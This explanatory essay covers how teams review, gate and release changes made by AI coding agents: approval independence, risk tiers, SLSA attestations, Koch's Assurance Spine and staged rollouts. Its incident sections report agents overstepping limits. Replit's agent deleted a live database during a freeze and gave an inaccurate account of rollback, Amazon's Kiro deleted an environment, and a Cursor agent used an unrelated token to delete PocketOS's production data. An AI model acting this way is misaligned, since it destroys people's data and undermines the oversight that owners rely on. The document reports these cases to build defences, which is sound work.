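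AI reviewers do worst on the instruction files that guide coding agents. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), they raised only about 3–4% of the problems that people had flagged in such files. In one case, the AI praised a file for what was wrong with it. These problems often depend on how a team works, which may not be clear from the file. A bad instruction can also affect every later change an agent makes, so a person should review these files even when they look like documentation.

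### Who is the author?

A normal approval rule is designed for changes that one person writes and another checks. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result, two names may appear on the pull request, but only one person has been involved.

If someone asks Copilot to create a pull request and then approves it, GitHub treats this as self-approval. GitHub's current *Review output from Copilot* states that where a repository requires approvals, "your approval" of Copilot's work does not count, so a second person has to approve it before the merge. An earlier version of the documentation made it clearer that "you" means the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. That person should still review the work.

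Changes from other agents should also be approved by someone other than the developer who requested them. That developer may have misunderstood the requirement, and will then tend to approve code that shares the misunderstanding. They also want the job finished. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer whose agent works under their name can't approve its changes. The rule is harder to enforce if the agent has its own account, as Clinton recommends for security, because the pull request then belongs to the agent and the developer's approval may count. Teams that use such accounts should record who requested each change and automatically reject that person's approval.

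A reviewer who tells the agent what to change can become an author of the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research finding that people involved in AI-written pull requests often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. If a reviewer tells the agent to replace half the design, someone else should check the replacement.

In August, GitHub (2026) added an option for Copilot to review pull requests that its own coding agent wrote. The review runs separately from the writing, so it may catch mistakes, but it is much less independent than a review by another person or another company's model. If Copilot's approval can satisfy a one-approval rule on such a change, the code might merge without anyone but the requester having read it. Teams should check their settings for this case before they enable Copilot's approvals. Some laws and audit standards also require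 different people to carry out certain steps, whatever the software allows.

### How much should people read?

Some engineers want a person to read every change because AI reviewers miss a lot and someone who understands the code has to be available when it breaks at night. Reading is also one of the main ways a team keeps a shared understanding of its software. However, a rule that requires approval can't ensure that the reviewer reads the change carefully. At Vercel, people approved 18% of pull requests within five minutes, and He and colleagues found that the median reviewer responded to the growing load by roughly doubling the number of approvals without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews with developers, does not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so many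 changes.

Anthropic, Intercom and Vercel have people concentrate on risky changes. After Vercel let low-risk changes through, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk ones fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0, and reviewers raised security concerns in 27% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6%. The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on recognizing the risk beforehand. Intercom's line of text looked harmless, and a classifier given only the diff would probably have rated it low-risk.

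A third group would put more of the effort into testing and production monitoring. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (Majors, 2026), Charity Majors argues that engineers have relied too heavily on reading code and too little on observing the running system, though she does not tell teams to abandon review now. Majors co-founded Honeycomb, a monitoring company that sells the tools this approach needs. Honeycomb deploys about every hour, with around 70 pull requests and one to three reverts on a typical workday, and usually recovers from a bad change within the hour. Because each deployment goes to all its users, this practice limits how long a fault lasts but not how many people it reaches, and an hour is long enough to leak customer data.

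Production monitoring is the only one of these that can find problems nobody anticipated, and every team needs it, but it is a poor substitute for review when harm is permanent or goes undetected. For most teams, the evidence favors having people read risky changes carefully and merging some routine ones unread. The case for reading every change is much stronger in a small project, where reviewers can keep up, or in a product where any defect could injure someone.

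### A rule for assigning tiers

A workable version needs only three tiers:

| Tier | Changes | Required approval |
|---|---|---|
| High | Login and permissions, payments, encryption, personal data, database migrations, infrastructure, build and deployment settings, new dependencies, official tests, agent instructions | A person who knows the code and did not request the change, plus AI review |
| Ordinary | Anything not listed in the other tiers | One person who did not request the change, helped by AI review |
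| Low | Documentation, styling, additional tests, features that are switched off | AI review and passing checks |

The team applies the following steps in order:

1. Use fixed rules to put any change that touches a listed file path in the high tier. No model can lower it.
2. Ask whether reverting the commit would undo the harm if the change were wrong. If not, it belongs in the high tier.
3. Allow a change into the low tier only if every part of it fits that row, it is small, and it comes from a trusted author. Vercel treats 100 or more changed files as high-risk, but most teams could set a far lower limit for automatic approval.
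4. Let a classifier or reviewer raise the tier but never lower it. If a reviewer fails to run or objects to a low-tier change, a person decides.
5. If anyone adds a commit, start again.

Vercel's classifier rates a change as low risk by default when it finds no evidence of danger. Defaulting to the ordinary tier would be safer, because an agent's most convincing mistakes don't look dangerous in a diff.

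For the temperature sensor, fixing a typo in the API's documentation is a low-tier change. Changing the code that formats a reading is ordinary-tier, and changing the code that decides which customer may read which device is high-tier. A pull request that contains all three gets the highest tier among them, which gives the engineer a good reason to split it.

Teams should introduce automatic approval gradually. Vercel first had its model label each pull request in a check that had no effect on merging, and spent about three weeks correcting the model's instructions. It then posted each label with the reasons as a comment, so that engineers could report mistakes. Only then did it let low-risk changes merge without human approval. It had decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against the system.

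After that, people need to keep checking a random sample of the automatic approvals. If they check 60 and find no serious defects, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious defects is no higher than about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no serious defects, and the limit covers only the kinds of defects the reviewers can find.

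## Tying evidence and approval to one exact artifact

Common tools only partly enforce the rule that checks must start again whenever anyone adds a commit. Suppose the agent working on the temperature service pushes commit A, the tests pass, and a reviewer approves it. An hour later, the agent pushes commit B to the same pull request to silence a compiler warning, and accidentally removes the check on which customer may read which device. If the team deploys B based on A's tests and approval, it is relying on genuine evidence about different code from what customers get.

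Evidence like this is stale, meaning it was valid for an earlier artifact version, policy, tool or piece of hardware.

### What GitHub does with commit B

GitHub catches the simplest form of the mistake. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check has to pass on the latest commit, so A's test results don't count for B. The difficulty is that GitHub can treat a check as passed when it never ran:

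| What happens to a required check on commit B | Result |
|---|---|
| It runs and fails | GitHub blocks the merge |
| A filter on file paths skips the whole workflow | The check stays pending, which blocks the merge |
| A condition skips a single job | GitHub reports success |
| The job depends on another job, which failed | GitHub skips the job, and the merge may go ahead |

A team might run its slow access-control tests only when a pull request touches certain folders. If the team writes that rule as a condition on the job, and B changes only files outside those folders, the tests don't run, but GitHub counts the requirement as met. CircleCI, which runs tests for other companies' projects, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company decided to report nothing instead, so that required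 checks must run. Teams on GitHub's own system can get a similar result by requiring one final job that always runs and fails unless every expected result is present and passing.

GitHub's *Status checks* adds that anyone with write permission can set the state of any check. An agent with that permission could mark its own commit as passing, unless the team requires the result to come from a particular GitHub App.

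Approvals need a separate setting. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user, lists changing code after review as a threat. Its remedy is for the platform to cancel approvals whenever the proposed change is modified. An early draft of SLSA did not require this because it would reduce productivity. The loss is greater with agents, which can push a dozen small fixes in an afternoon, but a team can avoid much of it by asking for review only once the agent has finished.

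Even then, the commit that reaches production may differ from both A and B, because merging often creates a new commit that combines the branch with the latest shared version. GitHub lets someone merge an up-to-date pull request on their own machine and push the result without running any check on that merge commit.

### From a commit to a signed statement

Teams usually deploy something built from a commit, such as a container image, so they also need evidence linking what they deploy to the commit. That evidence starts with the image's digest, usually a 64-character SHA-256 hash. A label such as `latest` can point to different images over time, so approving a label doesn't determine which image will run.

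A digest identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. For that, a build system can produce provenance, a record of how, from what and by which system it built the artifact, and sign it. A signed statement about an artifact, identified by its digest, is called an attestation. For the temperature service, the steps are:

1. The build system fetches the merged commit, builds the container image and computes the image's digest.
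2. It writes the provenance, which includes the builder, the source repository and commit, and the build parameters.
3. It puts these into an in-toto Statement, version 1, a standard format for claims about software. The subject gives the image's digest, the predicate type names the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the claim itself.
4. It signs the statement and wraps it in a standard envelope called DSSE. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the team doesn't have to guard a permanent key. As the guide *Verified Builds* explains, Sigstore ties the signature to the identity of the build workflow through a short-lived certificate, which it records in a public log.
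5. It stores the envelope where the deployment system can find it.

The same format can carry a test result, a security scan or a review. In each case, a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the statement, but not that the statement is complete or true. Kainan and Hershman of JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing builds, describe this limit of signatures in *Agentic process evidence* (2026).

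SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, the current version, in November 2025. Its build levels grade how trustworthy the provenance is. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that authenticates the provenance, and Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and from the signing key. Version 1.2 added a source code track, whose attestations describe how a commit was made, including whether it met the review requirements and which identities were involved. Tracks for the build environment and for dependencies are still in development.

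Provenance has no effect until somebody checks it. SLSA's *Build* recommends that a verifier first check the signature, the artifact's digest, the statement type, and whether it trusts the builder and up to what level. The verifier then compares the source repository, build type and parameters with expected values, and rejects any unrecognized parameter.

### Refusing an image at deployment

Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of servers. In Kubernetes, an admission controller checks each request to the system and can reject it before anything starts. Koch names Gatekeeper and Kyverno as examples. When someone tries to run a new image, the controller can look up the image's digest, fetch its attestations and check them against the company's policy. If an attestation is missing or wrong, the controller rejects the request and the old version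 keeps running.

The policy has to specify which signer and which artifact it accepts. *Verified Builds* warns that a policy that checks only for a valid signature accepts anything signed by anyone. VirtusLab's *Signing and Verifying Artifacts* adds that the signed statement must name the digest of the artifact the team is about to release. The Janssen Project, which publishes open-source login software, gives its users commands that check the signer's workflow, the service that confirmed the workflow's identity, and the source repository.

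Even a policy this specific would admit commit B, because it came from the right repository through the right pipeline and the provenance correctly lists it as the source. To block it, the policy must also require a test result and an approval for the commit listed in the provenance. SLSA's source attestations can supply part of that. Koch notes that admission controllers don't normally establish which requirements applied, how independent the checker was, or what the approval covered.

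### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a family of libraries for web developers. They used that process's identity to publish 84 malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that publishing them took six minutes and describes the packages as the first malicious ones on npm with valid SLSA provenance.

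SLSA (2026) acknowledges that the provenance was accurate. It named the correct repository, workflow and branch, because the build had run there. A customer who required the expected builder and source would therefore have accepted the packages. Provenance can show where a build came from, but not that the code is good or that the developers meant to ship it.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, which doesn't require isolated builds, and the attack exploited that lack of isolation. The SLSA project disputes several reports that the packages had reached Level 3, and argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. That seems right, though the configuration mistake that let the attackers in is outside SLSA's scope, and a malicious change that passed review would get valid provenance at any level.

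Both runs that published the packages failed after a test step caught a problem. TanStack's workflow had conditions for publishing, but the attackers' code bypassed them and sent the packages straight to npm. The conditions couldn't work as a gate because they were part of the process the attackers had taken over. SLSA suggests an alert for any package published from a failed run, which would have exposed the attack within minutes. It also recommends independent rebuilds, in which another party builds the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild gives a different digest from a tampered build.

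The malware spread to more than 170 packages and harmed other companies. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attack affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### The Assurance Spine

Attestation formats leave open whether a particular record is good enough for a particular release. Koch's Assurance Spine, published in September 2026, is a set of rules for deciding this. Its core is a ladder on which each step requires the ones before it:

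| Step | Question | How a release can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Does any evidence exist? | There is no test log |
| Structurally complete | Does it have all the required parts? | The log names no commit |
| Sufficient | Does it establish everything the claim needs? | Tests passed, but nobody with authority reviewed the change |
| Admissible | Does it apply to this exact artifact and policy, and is it current? | The log belongs to commit A |
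| Eligible | Has the release met every condition of this gate? | A mandatory claim is still open |
| Effect-authorized | Is all of this still true as the action starts? | The approver has since lost that authority |

Commit B fails at the fourth step. A gate that checks only whether a test log and an approval exist would stop after the first step and miss this failure.

**What a source may establish.** Koch gives each source of evidence a list of the properties it can establish, and keeps the lists where the agent cannot change them. A unit test cannot establish that a person with authority agreed. A review by a language model cannot establish that a separate organization checked the work, and a list of components cannot establish that the product meets its requirements. The rule is

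TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here *e* is one item of evidence, such as a test result. Properties(e) is everything *e* is claimed to establish, source(e) is the tool or process that supplied it, and Cap(source(e)) is that source's list. The symbol ∩ means only what appears in both. The strict version of the design rejects the whole item if any claimed property is outside its source's list.

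**Sufficiency.** A mandatory claim *c* has enough evidence only if

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), taken over every e where c ∈ supports(e) and result(e) = pass

- Req(c) is the set of properties that the claim needs.
- Supports(e) is the set of claims that the item addresses, so c ∈ supports(e) selects the items about this claim.
- Result(e) is pass, fail, error or unknown, and only a pass counts.
- ⋃ pools the trusted properties of all the selected items.
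- ⊆ means that everything on the left must also appear on the right.

A claim that customers can read only their own devices might require evidence both that the service meets this requirement and that a person with authority accepted the change. The official tests can provide the first and the review system the second, but additional passing tests can't substitute for that person's approval.

The formula alone would let a team rerun a check until it passed. Koch therefore also requires that no evidence for the claim report a failure or an error. One failed access test blocks the claim, however many others passed. As stated, the rule also blocks a claim when an unreliable test fails once and passes on the next run. This will annoy teams with many such tests, but the failure may be real.

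The formula covers kinds of evidence but not their error rates. A test suite that misses 15% of planted defects can have the same list of properties as one that misses 5%, and either can make a claim "sufficient". Teams still have to measure their gates' error rates separately.

Evidence is admissible only if it matches the artifact's type, reference and digest, as well as the digest of the policy the team fixed before verification. It must also be intact, traceable to its producer, current, independent enough, and valid for the environment where the product will run.

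Each piece of evidence has a list of what it depends on, such as the source code, requirements, tools, model or hardware, so that the team can judge whether it is current. After a change, the system marks the evidence as unchanged, needing another check, stale or unknown. The team can reuse it only if the list is complete and nothing on it has changed. Changing the compiler, for instance, invalidates tests of the compiled firmware but not the approval of the requirements. Replacing the model behind an AI reviewer invalidates that reviewer's findings but not a verified build attestation. These lists could save a team from repeating every check after every commit, but somebody has to keep them accurate, and Koch widens the checks whenever a list may be incomplete.

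**Eligibility.** A gate *g* opens when five conditions hold together:

Eligible(g) = C<sub>a</sub> ∧ I<sub>s</sub> ∧ A<sub>v</sub> ∧ R<sub>d</sub> ∧ X<sub>v</sub>

The symbol ∧ means "and". The terms mean, in order, that the gate has admitted the claims, the checkers are independent enough, the approvers' authority is valid, someone has dealt with the risks, and any exceptions are valid. The gate records its decision and reasons in a receipt that covers only one kind of effect.

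### Independence, exceptions and the last check

Independence is how far the checker is separated from the producer. Koch defines five classes, shown here with examples from software work:

| Class | Separation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | None: the same agent in the same context | An agent checks its own code as it writes |
| I1 | A fresh context | A new session of the same agent reviews the finished change |
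| I2 | A separate role, with protected requirements and tests | A review agent runs tests that the coding agent cannot edit |
| I3 | A separate authority: an authenticated checker who cannot change the artifact, policy or criteria | A release manager with read-only access to the code and the rules |
| I4 | A separate qualified person, team or organization, where the rules demand one | An outside test laboratory |

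Using a second model with a different prompt is not enough to reach I3 or I4. Many human reviewers don't reach I3 either, because they can push to the branch under review and so modify the artifact. The required class depends on the claim, so the same release might need only I1 for code style but I3 for access control.

Sometimes a team has a good reason to proceed without meeting a criterion. Koch separates five decisions that people often lump together:

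- A waiver suspends a criterion for a limited scope and time.
- A concession accepts a known defect in one specific case.
- A dispensation changes when an obligation is due but not what it requires.
- Accepting a residual risk means accepting the possible consequences. The failed check remains failed.
- A deferral leaves the problem open, and the work cannot advance.

If a valid exception covers an unmet requirement, the gate records "waived", never "pass". Anyone investigating a later failure can then see the exception, and the team can count how often it relies on exceptions. Nobody can waive the checks on identity, on the integrity of the gate and its receipts, or on which artifact the evidence concerns.

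Immediately before deployment, the system makes a final check. It confirms that the digests match, that the approver has the required authority, that the approval covers this action, and that nobody has already used it. The system should check and deploy atomically, so that nothing can change between the two steps. If the agent pushes artifact B after the gate has opened for artifact A, the digests no longer match and the deployment stops.

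The Spine is one author's design and has no field results yet, and Koch's code for running the agents doesn't yet include the most advanced admission rules. The design also depends on the requirements being right and on the systems that hold the source lists, identities and decision records not all being compromised. Koch proposes comparing the Spine with simpler gates, such as one that checks only whether the evidence is signed, and then running a field study. Until that work is done, nobody knows how much the full set of rules adds to a few well-chosen checks.

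### Evidence about the agent's sessions

Kainan and Hershman propose a process-evidence gate that covers what the agent did while producing a commit. The Spine treats this as one input among many. A commit shows what changed, but not which model and tools made the change or whether the agent read a password file while working.

In this design, software outside the agent's reach records each session. Once the commit exists, the software signs an in-toto Statement with the commit as its subject. The statement lists the models and tools used, the accountable person, any human reviewers, and the digest of every session log. Before a merge or deployment, the gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the right commit, and compares each log with its digest. It then applies fixed rules, such as requiring the model to be on the company's approved list. A separate model can check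 the logs for violations of rules written in prose, and its verdict becomes another signed record. The gate blocks the change if the evidence is missing.

If a company learns that an agent tool was compromised in March, it could also use the records to find every commit whose recorded sessions used that tool. But the search would miss any session that the recorder never captured, and the signature on the remaining logs would still be valid. Developers also rewrite their local history before merging, which changes the commit IDs. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend tying the evidence to the commit that lands on the main branch. That makes the record tidier, but a gate before the merge then has to work with a commit that the merge may replace.

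They report no results from running the system, and their employer could sell the storage it needs. TODO Group (2026), an association for companies' open-source offices, describes a related tool called OpenFab. It signs provenance for agent-made changes only after the checks pass. It can also require approval from a set number of people, such as two out of three, to stop anyone from merging their own change.

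### One company's experience

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report on a system in use at their own company, MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Five agent processes plan, write, review, test and reconcile changes. They coordinate through records on GitHub rather than private messages.

An approval there is valid only if the approver is on the trusted list, the target and action match, the version is the branch's latest commit, and the approval has not expired or been used before. A deployment also needs evidence from a source other than the request that started it. The team once saw a server accept a deployment request before the running program changed, so the system now checks which version is running and whether it is healthy.

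Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from three days in July, which covered 26 issues and pull requests. Five pull requests reached the step where the system ties a test release to an exact commit. Three were then released in the test environment, and the other two stopped before the merge.

One of the three then became the case of commits A and B. The system had verified the test release at 14:16, and at 14:59 a review led to a new commit. The system canceled the old approval and evidence and opened a replacement pull request. When the reviewing agent checked the replacement an hour later, its passing test results were still tied to an earlier state of the target branch, so the agent stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single episode, but it involved real work, and the system did what its designers intended.

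Strictness also caused a delay on the same change. Someone had approved the plan at 05:59, but the system rejected the message because it contained extra words. A correctly worded approval arrived two hours later.

The approval check's reliance on the approver's name is a more serious weakness than the small sample. MewDesign's automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, so GitHub's records can't reliably show whether a person or an agent wrote a given message. If that person is also a trusted approver, checking the name doesn't prove that a human made the decision. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a commit could arrive between the system's check and its action, which Koch's atomic check is meant to prevent. People still carry out every production merge and release.

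### What strict gates cost

Strict gates can also delay good work. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this for a system that advances work only if the task, artifact, report and reviewer all match its records. They gave three setups the same 20 benchmark bugs and 30 minutes for each. Two runs produced no valid score.

| Setup | Bugs fixed | Runs that completed LoopSkill's process |
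|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | – |
| Agent with a separate reviewer | 11 of 19 | – |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill did not fix any bugs that the ordinary agent had failed to fix. Seven of its patches were correct, but the system never accepted any of them as finished.

In eight of the 19 runs, the agent's report or patch record did not meet the required format, often because the agent had used the wrong digest or computed it the wrong way. Six runs failed because of problems setting up the task or matching its identity, three got stuck after messages went missing, and two broke startup or access rules. Most of these failures came from making a language model copy long identifiers and fill in strict forms. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should compute the digests and fill in the identifiers, leaving the model to write the code.

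The experiment is weak evidence about how much overhead such gates add in general. The researchers cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing early results, and half an hour leaves little time for paperwork. They also didn't measure how many bad changes LoopSkill would have stopped, so the study can't show whether the protection justifies the overhead.

Established tools also cause problems. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk published by the software security foundation OWASP, warns that missing attestations and signature errors appear as soon as a company starts enforcing provenance, and recommends introducing it one team at a time.

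The protections against commit B are among the easiest to add. A team can cancel old approvals after each push, make sure required tests actually run, deploy by digest, and have the admission controller compare the commit in the provenance with the one that people approved. None of these steps requires the agent to fill in a form. The full Spine requires far more, including source lists, dependency records and a service that can check and act in one step. The extra work is easier to justify for a database migration or a firmware update than for a web page that the team can replace in a minute.

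## Authorizing a production release and keeping it reversible

Checks on an artifact protect production only if every change must pass them. In three of the best-documented production incidents involving coding agents, the agent never submitted an artifact for checking, because it already had access to the live system.

### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from a user's prompts. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in production should have changed. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

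Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data, so the agent trying out new code could also reach the live records without having to find a credential. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since nothing stopped the commands.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback could not restore the database. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. During an incident, people should get the recovery options from the hosting company or its documentation, because the agent may be wrong about them too.

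Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation matters most, because it protects the live data even when the agent ignores its instructions.

### Amazon: two incidents and two accounts of each

In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to examine their cloud costs went down. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem, and its fix was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer operating them. The change went ahead without the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

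In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two. On March 2, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was a contributing cause. On March 5, the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

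Amazon disputes much of the coverage. Amazon published one reply about Kiro and another about the March outages:

| Point | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in December | Kiro deleted the environment | An engineer's misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
| Extent in December | 13 hours, one system | A brief, "extremely limited" event affecting one service in one of 39 regions |
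| A second AWS outage | Employees describe one involving an older AI tool | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |
| AI's part in the March outages | A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| New sign-off rule | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | No new approval rules for engineers who use AI |

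The accounts of the Kiro incident conflict less than their headlines do. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources don't deny that the engineer's role was too broad. Whether the deletion is blamed on user error or AI error, the agent held an engineer's production permissions and no second person had to approve its actions. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but a prompt to the same engineer doesn't involve a second person. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

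Amazon said that in March an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The engineer presumably used their own credential, so limits on agents would not have helped, but a check on the change itself might have.

The dispute over the sign-off rule is harder to settle. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* attributes the rule to a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that the rule did not exist. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, with the reference to AI-assisted changes removed from the later one.

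NDTV also describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing these systems must have two people review the change, document it in an approval tool, and pass automated reliability checks. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rules apply to every change to those systems, whether a person or a model wrote it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one about AI-assisted changes, since a reviewer often can't tell how much of a change came from a model.

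### PocketOS: a token for one job that could do every job

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
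2. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. It sent one deletion request to Railway, the company hosting the system. Railway's API accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared with it.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

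Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab later gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says they existed but concedes that the product didn't make the choice clear. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website, but the API deleted volumes immediately. The same API request made the backups appear to be gone, although Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway now delays both API deletions and the deletion of backups by 48 hours.

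Crane treats the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, as evidence of how the safeguards failed. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation. But Crane's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the confession, because the prompt told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked and the API ran one anyway. Either a sandbox that hid the token or a token that could only change domains would have stopped this request.

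Similar accidents have continued. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that the backups restored only part of the data. There is no reliable estimate of how often such accidents happen. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a survey of 300 engineering leaders in which 81% reported a production incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. That figure covers incidents of any size, and the survey's sponsor, Undo, sells debugging software.

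### Keeping production credentials away from agents

One remedy applies to all three incidents in which an agent acted directly. The agent may propose a production change, but a separate deployment system carries it out with credentials the agent never receives.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a precise rule for how much authority an agent should have when people and agents pass work along a chain:

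Authority = C<sub>1</sub> ∩ C<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ C<sub>n</sub>

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions at one link in the chain, and the agent may use only those that appear in every set. Suppose an engineer can deploy programs, change domains and delete volumes, and gives an agent permission to change domains for one hour. The agent can then only change domains, and after an hour it can do nothing. If it passes the work to a second agent, that agent can't gain any permission the first one lacked. Tallam's test code followed this rule in every trial and made each decision in microseconds, but the tests covered only the decision-making component and involved no live agents.

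A deployment system can also become a confused deputy, a program with broad permissions that a requester with fewer permissions tricks into misusing them. If the system checks only whether it has permission to delete a database itself, any agent that can send it a request can delete one. The system therefore also has to check whether the requester is allowed to make that request.

In practice, a release could go like this:

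1. **Request.** The agent names the artifact's digest, the target environment and the operation. Its own identity can read limited logs and submit requests, but cannot change production.
2. **Check.** The deployment system verifies the evidence and approvals for that digest, with an admission controller as a second check where the platform has one.
3. **Act.** The system obtains a credential that works only for this job and expires within minutes. It deploys the artifact, then confirms which version is running.
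4. **Separate destructive operations.** Permission to deploy does not include permission to delete a database, drop a column or replace an environment. Each needs an approval from a second person, who sees the resource's full name, its environment, the amount of data affected and the age of the last tested backup. The approval has to arrive through a channel the agent cannot use.
5. **Delay deletion.** The system first makes the resource unavailable and erases it later. The agent and the deployment system cannot shorten the delay.
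6. **Isolate backups.** Backups belong in a separate account with separate credentials. Production can add new copies but cannot alter or delete old ones, and the team regularly restores one to confirm that it works.

A deletion delay should be longer than the team would realistically take to notice the loss. A 48-hour delay is enough for a database whose absence stops the business at once. But if an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening, that delay ends on Sunday evening, possibly before anybody has looked for the archive.

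Teams that give agents a safer connection also have to find and revoke the long-lived tokens already in their files. Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. The PocketOS agent didn't use Railway's connection at all, and made a direct API request with an old token.

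### Releasing to a few users first

An authorized change can still be wrong, so teams limit how many people it reaches until they know it works. In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of the traffic while the old one handles the rest, and the share grows only if nothing looks wrong. According to paddo, Vercel releases to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Amazon starts with one machine, moves to a small region, and takes most of a week to reach every region.

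A feature flag is a setting that engineers can change without a new deployment. It lets them deploy code with a feature switched off, show the feature to selected users, or shut it off quickly. The flag has to be in the program already, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment the team wants to avoid.

Automatic rollback returns traffic to the old version when measurements cross a limit that the team chose beforehand. Stripe, a payments company, deployed its payment APIs 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%), while keeping reliability above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. A needless rollback takes some engineering time but does much less harm than failed payments, so a high false-block rate may be acceptable at this gate.

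Changes to settings need the same treatment as changes to code. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, changed a database permission. This caused a query to return duplicate rows, which made an automatically generated file too large for Cloudflare's software and crashed it. The outage lasted almost six hours. The defect was in the code, but no code release triggered it. An agent that can edit production settings or flags directly can bypass a staged release.

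Some faults also take longer to appear than any rollout stage lasts. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. One was an instruction to be less verbose, which had passed the company's internal tests. Comparing error rates for six hours would probably not have exposed these faults. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, longer waiting periods and broader tests for such changes.

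### A fault in 2% of writes

Suppose the temperature service saves a million readings an hour, each as a new record. A new version corrupts 2% of the readings it saves, and the team finds the fault after 15 minutes. The damage is

records damaged = writes per hour × hours × exposure × fault rate

where exposure is the share of traffic that the new version handles.

- **At 1% exposure:** 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 50 records.
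- **At full exposure:** 1,000,000 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.02 = 5,000 records.

This hundredfold difference depends on finding the fault equally fast in both cases. A slow rollout can do more damage than a fast one if its faults take longer to detect. If the new version ran unnoticed at 5% exposure for six hours, it would corrupt 6,000 records, more than a full release caught in 15 minutes.

The fault is also harder to find at low exposure. At 1%, only one in 5,000 of all new records is wrong, so an alarm on the service's overall numbers would probably miss it. The new version may report every save as successful, which leaves the error rate unchanged. The team therefore has to check the new version's records separately, for example by comparing a sample with the raw sensor values. A random sample of 200 of these records would contain at least one bad record about 98% of the time.

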